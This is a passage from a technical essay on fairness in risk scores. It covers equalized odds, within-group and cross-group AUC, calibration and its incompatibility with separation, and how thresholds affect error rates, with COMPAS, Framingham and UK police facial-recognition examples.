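This is an improvement, but subtracting the false positive rate from the true positive rate can still hide a violation of equality of odds. With the blood test and a common threshold of 1.5, the difference is 62 percentage points in both groups, even though the true positive rates are 69% and 93% and the false positive rates are 7% and 31%. An auditor needs to compare the two rates separately. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, measures equalized odds as the larger of the between-group gaps in these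 rates and reports the AUC gap separately.

### Ranking people across groups

The ordinary AUC of a group compares its positives with its own negatives. In a clinic or a court, members of different groups also compete with each other for the same places. Kallus and Zhou therefore define the *cross-group AUC*, or xAUC, as the chance that a random positive from one group outscores a random negative from the other:

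$$\mathrm{xAUC}(a,b) = P(R_1^a > R_0^b),$$

where R₁ᵃ is the score of a random positive in group a and R₀ᵇ is the score of a random negative in group b. The xAUC disparity is xAUC(a,b) − xAUC(b,a). Under separation the disparity is zero, because it makes no difference which group each person comes from.

For normal scores, the xAUC has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{xAUC}(a,b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{a1} - \mu_{b0}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{a1}^2 + \sigma_{b0}^2}}\right),$$

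where each μ is a mean and each σ² a variance, with subscripts for group and outcome. In the blood-test example, a positive from group a outscores a negative from group b with probability Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. A positive from group b outscores a negative from group a with probability Φ(3/√2) = 0.98. The measure detects the shift that the equal AUCs miss.

Kallus and Zhou found a similar pattern in real data from the Framingham study, a long-running American study of heart disease. They trained a model on 4,658 participants to predict coronary heart disease over ten years. Its AUC was 0.768 for both men and women. But men who developed the disease outscored women who did not in 79.5% of pairs, while women who developed it outscored men who did not in only 73.7%. The standard errors were 1.3 and 2.0 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. A clinic that gave preventive care to the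 patients with the highest scores would tend to overlook women who needed it.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica accused it of bias against black defendants because its error rates differed by race. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score was fair partly because its AUC was about the same for black and white defendants, which it called "accuracy equity".

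To test that defence, Kallus and Zhou trained their own logistic regression on data about 6,167 COMPAS defendants and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. (They coded not reoffending as Y = 1, but here Y = 1 means reoffending and a high score means high risk.) A black reoffender outscored a white non-reoffender 81.3% of the time, while a white reoffender outscored a black non-reoffender only 60.4% of the time. A different algorithm, designed for ranking, gave nearly the same gap. The logistic regression's AUC was 0.737 for black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, so comparing only the AUCs would suggest that the model worked slightly better for black defendants.

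Kallus and Zhou also compared how often each group was misranked. Black reoffenders outscored a random non-reoffender of either race 76.6% of the time, compared with 64.1% for white reoffenders, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. The gap for non-reoffenders was smaller, at 8.3 points: a random reoffender outscored white non-reoffenders 78.1% of the time and black non-reoffenders 69.8% of the time. The largest disparity therefore favored white reoffenders, who were more often ranked as lower risk than people who did not reoffend.

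Developers still use these measures as targets. *FairPOT* (2025) counts a score as fair if its xAUC disparity is below a chosen tolerance, and *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) trains models to reduce AUC disparities both within and between groups. A model can meet such a target and still be unfair at the thresholds that matter. Vogel and colleagues trained a score for high income to have equal cross-group AUCs for women and men, and these AUCs were equal on the test data. But high-earning women then had higher scores overall than high-earning men, and low-earning men had higher scores than low-earning women, so the two differences cancelled out in the xAUC disparity.

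### The COMPAS score on four measures

Becker and colleagues applied several measures to the COMPAS score, which runs from 1 to 10, in data on 7,214 defendants. For separation, they averaged the gap between black and white defendants' error rates over thresholds drawn from the scores in the data. For the ROC curves, they averaged the vertical distance between the two groups' curves. A *cross-group ROC curve* plots one group's true positive rate against the other group's false positive rate, and the area under this curve is the xAUC.

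| Gap between black and white defendants | Size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rates | 0.161 | < 0.01 |
| True positive rates | 0.154 | < 0.01 |
| ROC curves within each group | 0.016 | 0.31 |
| Cross-group ROC curves | 0.273 | < 0.01 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if race made no difference. A value of 0.31 does not prove that the two within-group curves are the same, but the average distance between them, 1.6 percentage points, is small either way. That distance also means that the AUCs differ by at most 0.016. But at a typical threshold, black and white defendants' error rates differ by about 16 percentage points. Black defendants have higher true and false positive rates across the whole range of scores.

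COMPAS is therefore a real example of ROC curves that nearly match even though a common threshold falls at different points on them. Northpointe was right that the score ranked defendants about equally well within each race, but ProPublica was also right that courts using a common threshold would have different error rates for each. Equal AUCs did not answer ProPublica's accusation, because shifting all of one group's scores can change its error rates at that threshold while leaving its AUC the same.

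A higher ROC curve for one group might even suggest that a model favours that group when it actually puts the group at a disadvantage. Becker and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The ROC curve for women was above the curve for men almost everywhere, by 0.050 on average. But at every common threshold, women who earned more than $50,000 were less likely than men who did to score above the threshold, by 0.107 on average. Among people who earned less, women were also less likely to score above the threshold, by 0.164 on average. If a high score led to a loan, women would be at a disadvantage at every threshold.

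### Which condition implies which

Separation implies every other condition in the table below. Matching curves imply equal AUCs within groups, but not across them.

| Condition | What follows from it | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Separation, or identical ROC curves | Equal error rates at every common threshold, and all the conditions below | |
| Matching ROC curves | Equal AUCs within groups | Equal error rates at any common threshold (the blood test) |
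| Equal AUCs within groups | The groups' curves meet somewhere between their endpoints | Matching curves (the bank), or equal cross-group AUCs (the Framingham model) |
| Equal cross-group AUCs | The two cross-group curves meet somewhere between their endpoints | Equal AUCs within groups |

In the last entry, group a of the blood test is unchanged, and group b's readings are centred on −1 for negatives and 3 for positives. Both cross-group AUCs are then 0.983, but the AUC is 0.998 within group b and 0.921 within group a.

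A score can satisfy every sensible condition equating two AUCs and still violate separation. Vogel and colleagues prove that each such condition is a weighted sum of five elementary ones. One compares the two groups' negatives, one compares their positives, and three compare positives with negatives. In the earlier case, every positive in group a scores 0.5 and the positives in group b are split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. If every negative scores 0.1, all five conditions hold. Every positive outscores every negative, so the AUCs comparing positives with negatives are all 1, within and across groups, and a positive from group a outscores one from group b exactly half the time. The true positive rates are still as unequal as before, so separation fails.

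The score satisfies separation if the groups' whole ROC curves match, the two whole cross-group curves also match, and all four score distributions are continuous and cover the same range without gaps. To see why, let φ again be the relabelling that turns group b's thresholds into group a's. Comparing the heights of the cross-group curves at the same false positive rate shows that applying φ twice must return every threshold to its starting value. Since φ is increasing, if φ(t) were above t, then φ(φ(t)) would be higher still, and the same argument rules out φ(t) below t. So φ leaves every threshold unchanged, and separation holds. Becker and colleagues state that the absence of both kinds of ROC gap does not imply separation. That is true in general, but counterexamples need scores with gaps or different ranges, as in the example with perfect ranking.

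## Why the same score then means different risks

In the example with three score values, the score satisfies separation, but a score of 0.8 means a different risk in each group. Among patients who score 0.8, 300 of 350 in group a have the event (85.7%), compared with 120 of 200 in group b (60%). By Bayes' rule, when base rates differ, separation forces such a difference at every score that occurs both among patients who have the event and among patients who don't.

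### Bayes' rule in terms of odds

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). For people in group a with score r, Bayes' rule gives the odds that Y = 1 as

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a)}{P(Y=0 \mid R=r, A=a)} = \frac{P(R=r \mid Y=1, A=a)}{P(R=r \mid Y=0, A=a)} \times \frac{P(Y=1 \mid A=a)}{P(Y=0 \mid A=a)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, how many times as common the score is among positives as among negatives. The second is the group's *prior odds*, which depend only on its base rate. For a continuous score, densities replace the probabilities of single scores.

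Under separation, positives have the same score distribution in every group, and so do negatives, so each score has the same likelihood ratio in every group. Multiplying that ratio by a group's prior odds gives the odds of a positive outcome at that score. Groups with different prior odds therefore have different risks at the same score, unless only negatives or only positives receive it. The likelihood ratio is then zero or infinite, and the outcome is certain.

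In the example, the prior odds are 1 in group a (a base rate of 50%) and 1/4 in group b (20%).

| Score | Likelihood ratio | Risk in group a | Risk in group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1/0.6 = 1/6 | 14.3% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 0.3/0.3 = 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.6/0.1 = 6 | 85.7% | 60% |

The odds in group a are four times those in group b in every row, just as the prior odds are. Relabeling the scores can't fix this if both groups get the same new labels. If the clinic renames 0.8 as 0.7, patients in group a with an 85.7% risk and patients in group b with a 60% risk still share a label.

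The effect can be large at realistic base rates. Among the Stanford patients, the base rate was 0.6% at ages 40 to 55 and 4.0% at 75 and over. If a score satisfied separation across these age bands, patients with a score value whose likelihood ratio was 10 would have a risk of about 6% in the younger band and 29% in the older one.

### Evidence and belief

Statisticians call the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the *weight of evidence*. By Bayes' rule, the log odds after seeing the score are the prior log odds plus the weight of evidence. Separation gives a score the same weight of evidence in every group, whereas calibration makes it imply the same probability. In the example, a score of 0.4 has zero weight of evidence, so a doctor who sees it should still estimate the risk at the base rate, which is 50% for one group and 20% for the other.

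When people say that a score "means the same" in two groups, they can mean that it is equally strong evidence in both or that it implies the same risk in both. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, explain calibration as the idea that a score should have the same "evidential import" for each group. But their example compares the shares of people with a score of 0.8 who turn out to have the predicted property, which in Bayesian terms concerns the resulting belief rather than the evidence. If a medical test detects a disease equally well in everyone, for example, a positive result is equally strong evidence in every population, but a larger share of positive results are false alarms where the disease is rare.

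Separation requires a little more than equal likelihood ratios. Each score must also be equally common among both groups' positives, and equally common among their negatives. Suppose the scores 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 went to 5%, 65% and 30% of group b's positives, and to 30%, 65% and 5% of its negatives. The likelihood ratios would still be 1/6, 1 and 6, but separation would fail because only 30% of group b's positives would score 0.8, compared with 60% of group a's.

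### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

The best-known result on this conflict, from Kleinberg and colleagues, relies on a weaker assumption than full separation. It assumes only the two balance conditions, which require the average score among positives to be the same in each group, and the average score among negatives to be the same in each group. They prove that if such a score is also calibrated within groups, then either the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly.

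The proof takes two lines. Let x be the average score of the negatives and y the average score of the positives, which balance makes common to both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so in each group

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p.$$

This is the equation of a line through the point x = 0, y = 1, with a slope that depends on p. If the base rates differ, the two lines cross only at that point, where every negative scores 0 and every positive scores 1. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the equations are x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1. Subtracting the first from the second gives 3x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1.

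If we replace each patient's score in the running example with the true risk for that score in the patient's own group, the new score is calibrated within groups but no longer balanced. The scores 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 become 0.143, 0.5 and 0.857 in group a, and 0.04, 0.2 and 0.6 in group b. The average score for positives was 0.61 in both groups and is now 0.68 in group a and 0.42 in group b. The average for negatives was 0.26 in both groups and is now 0.32 in group a and 0.14 in group b.

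One might hope to escape by asking for less than calibration. The proof uses calibration only to make each group's average score equal its base rate, and Stewart and colleagues weaken even that. *Base rate tracking* allows the average score to miss the base rate, provided it misses by the same amount and in the same direction in every group. The gap between the groups' average scores must then equal the gap between their base rates. But under the balance conditions, the gap in average scores is

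(difference in base rates) × (y − x),

so base rate tracking requires y − x = 1, which again means perfect prediction. Comparing ratios of average scores to base rates, instead of differences, leads to the same result.

The formula also shows how a balanced score misstates risk. In the original example y − x is 0.35, so a 30-point difference in base rates shrinks to 10.5 points in average scores. The average is 0.435 in group a, below its base rate of 0.5, and 0.33 in group b, above its base rate of 0.2. *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) describes the same effect for decisions. If error rates are equal, the groups' predicted outcomes differ by less than their observed outcomes. Anyone who demands equal error rates is therefore also demanding a partial move towards demographic parity, perhaps without intending it.

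Some conditions weaker than calibration are compatible with equalized odds even when base rates differ. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose one called *Spanning* and prove that it is compatible. It requires only that a group's base rate lie between the group's lowest and highest scores. In their examples with fractional scores, every positive scores higher than every negative, which makes this compatibility look more special than it is. The three-valued score also satisfies both Spanning and separation, even though it makes plenty of mistakes. But Spanning is a very weak condition, since it rules out a score that rates every member of a group above the group's base rate and allows nearly anything else.

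### Exact conditions and near misses

The theorem combines full calibration with a weakened form of separation. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a companion result that keeps full separation and weakens calibration. It requires only that people with the same score have the same risk in both groups, whatever that risk is, a condition *Classification* calls *sufficiency*. If the base rates differ, only a score that determines the outcome can satisfy both separation and sufficiency. The textbook had already proved the two incompatible, but under an assumption that excluded perfect scores. The Bayes calculation gives the same result, because equal likelihood ratios and unequal prior odds produce equal risks only if every likelihood ratio is zero or infinite.

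Real scores satisfy these conditions only approximately, so it matters how fast the conflict fades as the conditions loosen. Smola and Smola derive an exact identity. For a calibrated score, let d₁ be the average score of group a's positives minus that of group b's, and let d₀ be the same difference for negatives. Then

$$p_b\, d_1 + (1-p_b)\, d_0 = (p_a - p_b)\,\big[(1-y_a) + x_a\big],$$

where p_a and p_b are the base rates, and y_a and x_a are the average scores of group a's positives and negatives. The bracket is the distance of these averages from their perfect values of 1 and 0. In the recalibrated example, the left side is 0.2 × 0.255 + 0.8 × 0.177 = 0.193, and the right side is 0.3 × (0.321 + 0.321) = 0.193.

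The imbalance that calibration forces on a score is therefore proportional to the difference in base rates and to how badly the score predicts. The bracket is never less than the average distance between score and outcome in group a, which gives a quick lower bound for real cases. In the COMPAS data that Smola and Smola used, the reoffending rates of black and white defendants differ by 13.2 percentage points. Suppose a calibrated score misses the outcome by 0.4 on average (a constant score of 50% would miss by 0.5). The weighted gap must then be at least 0.132 × 0.4 = 0.053, so the average scores of the two races must differ by at least five percentage points among reoffenders, non-reoffenders or both.

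Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem, but with a looser bound. Suppose calibration and both balance conditions hold to within 1% and the base rates are 50% and 20%. Their formula implies that positives must score at least 0.895 on average. The newer bound, which is proportional to the tolerances rather than their square roots, raises this minimum to about 0.94. Both figures are far above what a clinical risk score could achieve.

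A decomposition in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria* (2021) leads to another measure of the conflict, based on mutual information. For a calibrated score, the amount by which separation fails equals the information the score carries about a person's group minus the information the outcome carries about it. The recalibrated example is an extreme case because no score value occurs in both groups, so a patient's score reveals their group.

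### Calibrated scores with equal error rates at one cut-off

All of these results apply both demands to the same score. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, apply them to different things. They require the score to be calibrated within groups and the yes-or-no decision to satisfy equality of odds at one cut-off, the same for everyone. This is often possible, and the recalibrated example already does it at some cut-offs:

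| Cut-off | Group a: true positive rate | Group a: false positive rate | Group b: true positive rate | Group b: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.55, the clinic treats exactly the patients who originally scored 0.8, in both groups. At 0.45, it also treats the patients in group a who originally scored 0.4, because their risk is 50%, but not the patients in group b with the same original score, because their risk is 20%.

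Likelihood ratios explain the pattern. To reach a risk of 55%, a patient needs a likelihood ratio of at least 1.2 in group a and 4.9 in group b, because group b starts from lower odds. The only possible ratios are 1/6, 1 and 6, so in both groups only patients with a ratio of 6 reach 55%. To reach 45%, a patient needs a ratio of at least 0.8 in group a and 3.3 in group b, so patients with a ratio of 1 reach it in group a but not in group b.

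Reich and Vijaykumar also work out exactly when such a score exists. A decision rule can come from a cut-off c on some calibrated score if and only if, in each group, the event rate is at least c among people who get a "yes" and below c among those who get a "no". The condition is necessary because scores that are all at or above c cannot average less than c. It is sufficient because a developer can give each person the event rate among people in their group who got the same decision, which produces a calibrated score with two values per group.

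Under the rule that treats only patients who originally scored 0.8, 85.7% of treated patients in group a have the event, as do 30.8% of untreated patients. In group b the figures are 60% and 10%. Using these percentages as the patients' scores gives a calibrated score whose error rates are the same in both groups at every cut-off above 30.8% and up to 60%. That range includes 0.45, where the three-valued version failed. But patients in group a with risks of 14.3% and 50% now share a score of 30.8%, and the mean squared error over both groups rises from 0.138 to 0.151. Reich and Vijaykumar use a more general form of this method. When the cut-off is uncertain, they keep all scores out of an interval around it and accept lower accuracy.

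A cut-off of 0.7 has no useful solution, because the information in the example cannot identify anyone in group b as having a risk above 60%, so equal error rates would mean treating nobody in group a either. Better data would help, because the more accurately a model can predict in both groups, the wider the range of cut-offs at which calibration and equality of odds are compatible.

Reich and Vijaykumar tried the method on COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with a cut-off at a 54% risk of reoffending. They eliminated the difference in error rates between black and white defendants and kept the scores calibrated. In a second test, they used an American household survey to predict who could pay rent, mortgage and utility bills, and imagined a lender that approves only people with about a 90% chance of paying. With the most accurate score, the lender would approve 79.5% of the more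 educated people who could pay and 66.1% of the less educated. With the adjusted scores, both figures were 72.7%, and the lender's loss rose from 0.517 to 0.532. Keeping the scores calibrated did not add to that loss, and the score's mean squared error rose only from 0.072 to 0.073. Because the lending test required only equal opportunity, the other error rate still differed between the groups, at 29.9% and 33.9%.

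### How much the reconciliation leaves unequal

The running example makes equality at a single cut-off look easier than it usually is, because its scores have wide gaps between them. In the blood test, readings are centred on 0 for negatives and 2 for positives, and this time there is no shift between the groups. If the base rates are 50% in group a and 20% in group b, and the clinic converts each reading into a calibrated risk, a patient in group b needs a reading 0.69 units higher than a patient in group a to reach any given risk. At a cut-off of 50%, the true positive rates are 84% in group a and 62% in group b, and the false positive rates are 16% and 5%. The two groups still have the same ROC curve, because calibration only relabels each group's readings, but a given cut-off falls at a different point on the curve in each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026)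 plots a similar case with base rates of 50% and 30% and finds that the gap in error rates "does not close anywhere".

Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, proves that this is typical. Suppose that a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, that risk rises with the score, and that the higher the score, the more common it is overall in one group relative to the other. Then the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate at every cut-off with some people on each side. COMPAS scores approximately meet these conditions for black and white defendants. The recalibrated example does not, because 0.143 occurs only in group a, 0.2 only in group b and 0.5 only in group a.

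This is consistent with the successful repair of COMPAS, because Reich and Vijaykumar changed the scores. Their method uses each person's group and randomly moves some people to a different score. So calibration and equal error rates at one cut-off are often compatible in principle, but a developer who only trains an accurate, calibrated model should not expect both.

Even after a successful reconciliation, a "yes" still means different risks in different groups. Benger and Ligett (2026) point out in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that applying a cut-off to a score always preserves separation, but generally destroys the equality of risks that a calibrated score provides. In the recalibrated example, a "yes" at the 0.55 cut-off means an 85.7% risk in group a and a 60% risk in group b. A doctor who sees the scores can tell these patients apart, but a nurse who sees only a "high risk"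 flag cannot. Choosing a better score would not fix this, because the flag is itself a score with two values. Chouldechova proved in 2017 that if base rates differ, a decision with equal error rates cannot also have equal event rates among the people who get a "yes", unless it has no true positives or no false positives.

Calibration and equal error rates also stop being compatible as the range of cut-offs grows. Since a group's average scores are its true and false positive rates averaged over all thresholds, the identity of Smola and Smola fixes a weighted total of the gaps in those rates. This total is 0.193 for the calibrated score with three values per group, and 0.218 for the cruder version, which has equal error rates at every cut-off from 30.8% to 60%. Removing the scores in the middle of the scale raised the total because the cruder score predicts less well. For a calibrated score,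 the total is zero only if the score predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. A clinic with one settled cut-off may therefore have both calibration and equal error rates, but a developer who promises equal error rates at every cut-off has to give up calibration.

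## What a user can change without unequalising the error rates

A user who gives up calibration for a score that satisfies separation can, as Pfohl and colleagues put it, "freely adjust the decision threshold of the model without violating equality of odds." The same reasoning covers several other changes, but ordinary actions by the user can also make the error rates unequal.

### A threshold that police raised and then lowered

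British police have had trouble with a score that lacks this property. To identify an unknown person in a picture, they search about 19 million custody photographs with software built by Cognitec and bought by the Home Office, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software scores how similar each photograph is to the picture, and officers review those that score above a threshold. The score measures similarity rather than risk, but thresholds work the same way. A true positive is a search that finds the right person, and a false positive is a search that returns somebody when the right person is not in the database.

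The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives error rates from a test with 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 photographs:

| Threshold | True positives: Asian | Black | White | False positives: Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

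No threshold in the table makes both error rates equal across the groups. At 0.9 there are no false positives, but the software misses 13% of the Black volunteers and 2% of the Asian ones. At 0.8 it finds nearly everyone, but false positives are far more common in searches for Black and Asian people than in searches for White people.

Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. The chiefs reversed the change the following month after forces complained that they were getting too few leads. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective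 Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). If the score had satisfied separation, the chiefs would still have had to weigh leads against false matches, but any threshold they chose would have given every ethnic group the same error rates.

### Changes that keep the error rates equal

The table below compares eight policies applied to the three-valued score, with 1,000 patients in each group and base rates of 50% in group a and 20% in group b. Only the first four keep the error rates equal.

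| What the clinic does | True positive rate: a, b | False positive rate: a, b |
|---|---|---|
| Treats patients who score 0.8 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.10 |
| Also treats those who score 0.4 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| Fills 1,000 places from one pooled list | 0.83, 0.83 | 0.33, 0.33 |
| Treats at 0.8 after group a's base rate falls to 30% | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.10 |
| Fills 200 places per group from separate lists | 0.34, 0.60 | 0.06, 0.10 |
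| Recalibrates each group and treats at a 45% risk | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.10 |
| Treats at 0.8, or at 0.4 with a family history on file | 0.78, 0.66 | 0.28, 0.16 |
| Treats at 0.8 where group b's positives have milder disease | 0.60, 0.42 | 0.10, 0.10 |

If the clinic decides that a missed heart attack is worse than it had thought, it lowers the threshold for everyone. Both groups move together from the first row to the second.

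A clinic can change its capacity and keep the error rates equal if it treats the top k patients on a pooled list, because the score of the last patient to get a place is then a common threshold for both groups. With 1,000 places, the clinic takes all 550 patients who score 0.8 and draws lots for the other 450 places among the 600 who score 0.4. Each of those 600 has a 75% chance of a place, so the true positive rate is 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.825 in both groups.

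A user can divide the scores into several bands, each with its own action. If the clinic gives advice from a score of 0.1, orders more tests from 0.4 and prescribes the drug from 0.8, 30% of the positives in each group get the tests and 60% get the drug. The clinic can later move the borders or add a band.

If group a's base rate falls to 30%, the group has 300 positives and 700 negatives. Provided the score distributions within each outcome stay the same, 180 of the positives and 70 of the negatives score 0.8, so the rates are still 0.6 and 0.1. Any score keeps its error rates under such a change, whether or not it satisfies separation. Calibration is less robust, because the risk at a score of 0.8 in group a falls from 86% to 72%, and a score that had been calibrated would now overstate it.

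### Changes that make them unequal

Few clinics would openly set a different threshold for each race or sex, but separate quotas have the same effect. If each group gets 200 places, all 200 patients in group b who score 0.8 get one, while the 350 patients in group a with the same score have to compete for theirs.

The error rates can also become unequal when nobody uses group membership to make decisions. Suppose one hospital treats patients who score at least 0.4, and another, with fewer places, treats those who score at least 0.8. Within each hospital, the two groups have equal error rates. But if 80% of group a's positives and 20% of group b's attend the first hospital, and the rest attend the second, the overall true positive rates are 0.84 for group a and 0.66 for group b. A developer's promise of equal error rates therefore holds for a whole health system only if every hospital uses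 the same threshold or both groups are spread across the hospitals in the same proportions.

A clinic that recalibrates by group converts each score into the risk for the patient's group. If it then treats at 45% risk, it is using a score threshold of 0.4 in group a and 0.8 in group b, as in the recalibrated example.

*Other information.* Suppose the clinic treats patients who score 0.4 only if their records include a family history of heart disease. Among patients with that score, 60% of group a and 20% of group b have such a record, whatever their outcome, perhaps because group a has had better access to doctors. The true positive rates are then 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78 for group a and 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.66 for group b.

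Extra information can unequalise the error rates even if it satisfies separation by itself. Suppose half of the positives in each group have a high score, and half have a high result on a second test. The two halves are the same patients in group a but different patients in group b. A clinic that treats anyone who is high on either measure will treat half of the positives in group a and all of them in group b. To prevent this, the developer would have to match the joint distribution of the score and the test across groups, which is impossible if the developer doesn't know what else the user will look at.

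This is probably the most common failure, because professionals rarely act on a score alone. The Home Office tells police to look for corroborating evidence before acting on a facial match. That is sensible, but it means equal error rates in the software would not guarantee equal error rates among the people police then investigate.

A different mix of cases can make the error rates unequal, because some positives are easier to detect than others. Suppose half of the positives in each group have severe disease, and 90% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones score 0.8. The true positive rate is then 60% in both groups. At another clinic, only 20% of group b's positives are severe, so their true positive rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%, while group a's is still 60%. Petersen and colleagues note that a yes-or-no outcome can hide such differences, because two groups can have the same incidence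 of a disease but different severity.

If the mix of severe and mild cases changes by the same amount in both groups, the rates stay equal as long as the score detects severe cases equally well in each group, and mild cases too. Separation doesn't guarantee that. In group a, 90% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones might score 0.8, compared with 80% and 40% in group b. Both groups average 60% when half their cases are severe. At a clinic where 20% of each group's cases are severe, the rates would be 42% in group a and 48% in group b.

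When base rates change, the mix often changes too. A successful campaign against smoking would lower the rate of heart attacks mainly by preventing them in smokers, who tend to have high scores. The people who still had heart attacks would have lower scores on average, and the drop would be larger in whichever group had smoked more. So the assumption that only the base rate changes is a strong one. Even using the score at a neighbouring clinic could be risky, since Pfohl and colleagues could not rule out that selection into their records, or loss from them, differed by age, gender and race.

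Picture quality plays a similar role in facial recognition. The National Physical Laboratory warns that the range of scores changes with image quality, so police may need to adjust the threshold to suit the use. The pictures of volunteers in its test were generally good, but police often work from security camera images, so the test's error rates may be a poor guide to those in real searches.

### The threshold that minimizes costs

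Some of these failures are accidents, but a user may also have a good reason to abandon the common threshold. The policy with the lowest expected loss is still to treat everyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + k), or whose odds are above 1/k, where k is the loss from a missed event relative to that from an unnecessary treatment. If the prior odds are 1 in group a and 1/4 in group b, a patient needs a likelihood ratio above 1/k in group a and above 4/k in group b. Changing k changes both thresholds, but group b's is always four times group a's, so a clinic that follows this policy will generally need two likelihood-ratio thresholds.

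The next table counts each needless treatment as one unit of cost and each missed event as k units, for all 2,000 patients.

| k | Treat above a risk of | Cheapest threshold: a, b | Cost | Cheapest common threshold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0.4, 0.8 | 540 | 0.4 | 660 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.4, 0.4 | 870 | 0.4 | 870 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.1, 0.4 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 1,150 |

Keeping the error rates equal raises the cost by 22% when k is 2 and by 15% when k is 9. It doesn't raise the cost when k is 5, but only because the score has so few values. With a continuous score, there would usually be some patients whom the clinic would treat if they belonged to group a but not if they belonged to group b.

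A user can take costs into account and keep the error rates equal by calculating risks for the two groups together. Of the 600 patients who score 0.4, 210 are positives, so their pooled risk is 35%. The pooled risks at 0.1 and 0.8 are 8% and 76%. In every row of the table, treating everyone whose pooled risk is above 1/(1 + k) gives the common threshold with the lowest cost. But among patients with a pooled risk of 35%, the risk is 50% in group a and 20% in group b, and a doctor who knows this will find it hard to treat them alike.

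Developers can't easily prevent users from acting on what they know about a person's group. Chen and Wu say an advantage of their method is that nobody needs to know a person's group once the model is in use. That may be enough for a lender that never sees its applicants, but a doctor can see a patient's age and usually their sex. Pfohl and colleagues caution that they did not study how their model's errors would affect patients in the long run. Equality of odds concerns only error rates, and a user who cares about total harm may reasonably decide that it isn't worth preserving.

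### What stays unequal

Even if the user uses a common threshold, the groups differ in other ways. At the upper cut of the running example, the clinic flags 35% of group a, of whom 86% are true positives, and 20% of group b, of whom 60% are. At the lower cut, it flags 65% of group a, of whom 69% are true positives, and 50% of group b, of whom 36% are. Lowering the threshold therefore widens the gap in the share of flagged people who are true positives from 26 percentage points to 33, even though the error rates are equal across groups at both cuts.

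When places are scarce, people may care most about how many go to each group. Petersen and colleagues suggest that a group's share of the places could match its share of the positives. In the example, group a has 71% of the positives but gets 64% of the places at the upper cut and 57% at the lower one. A score that satisfies separation can meet this standard only if the base rates are equal or there are no false positives. Otherwise, false positives give extra places to the group with more healthy people.

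Equal error rates also do not determine how often each group goes through the system. The National Physical Laboratory looked at searches for people who were not in the database, using a threshold of 0.7. When it spread the searches evenly over six combinations of ethnicity and gender, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches and White men 4%. When it weighted the searches to resemble actual arrests, their shares were 9% and 29%. It concluded that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

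### Equality over a range of thresholds

Few users need every threshold between 0 and 1. A bank, for example, may lend only when the risk of default is small. Vogel and colleagues argue that matching the whole distribution would often ruin a score's ability to rank people, and that the developer should match it only over the range that matters.

Equality from threshold s to threshold u requires that, within each outcome, the groups have the same share of people above u and the same distribution of scores between s and u. The developer can arrange scores outside the range to predict as well as possible. The user can then move a single cut-off within the range, or use several bands whose borders all lie inside it. A pooled list also works if the last place goes to someone with a score in the range. But if a dose rises with the score all the way up the scale, the distribution of doses within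 each outcome can now differ between groups, because it depends on how scores are distributed above u.

The developer doesn't have to check every threshold in the range. Vogel and colleagues prove that if the gap between the groups is at most ε at each of a series of points, then between neighbouring points it is at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{B + b}{2b} \times (\text{distance between the points}),$$

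where b and B are the lowest and highest values that the score densities take. They measure distance by the share of one group above the threshold. If the densities stay between 0.5 and 2 and the points are 2 percentage points apart, the second term is 5 percentage points. The bound is useless if a density comes close to zero, because scores can then bunch up between two points without the developer noticing. In practice a few points may be enough. On the COMPAS data and on census data about income, they trained scores to match at only two points, the thresholds that an eighth and a quarter of one group exceed, and found that the groups nearly matched at all the higher thresholds too.

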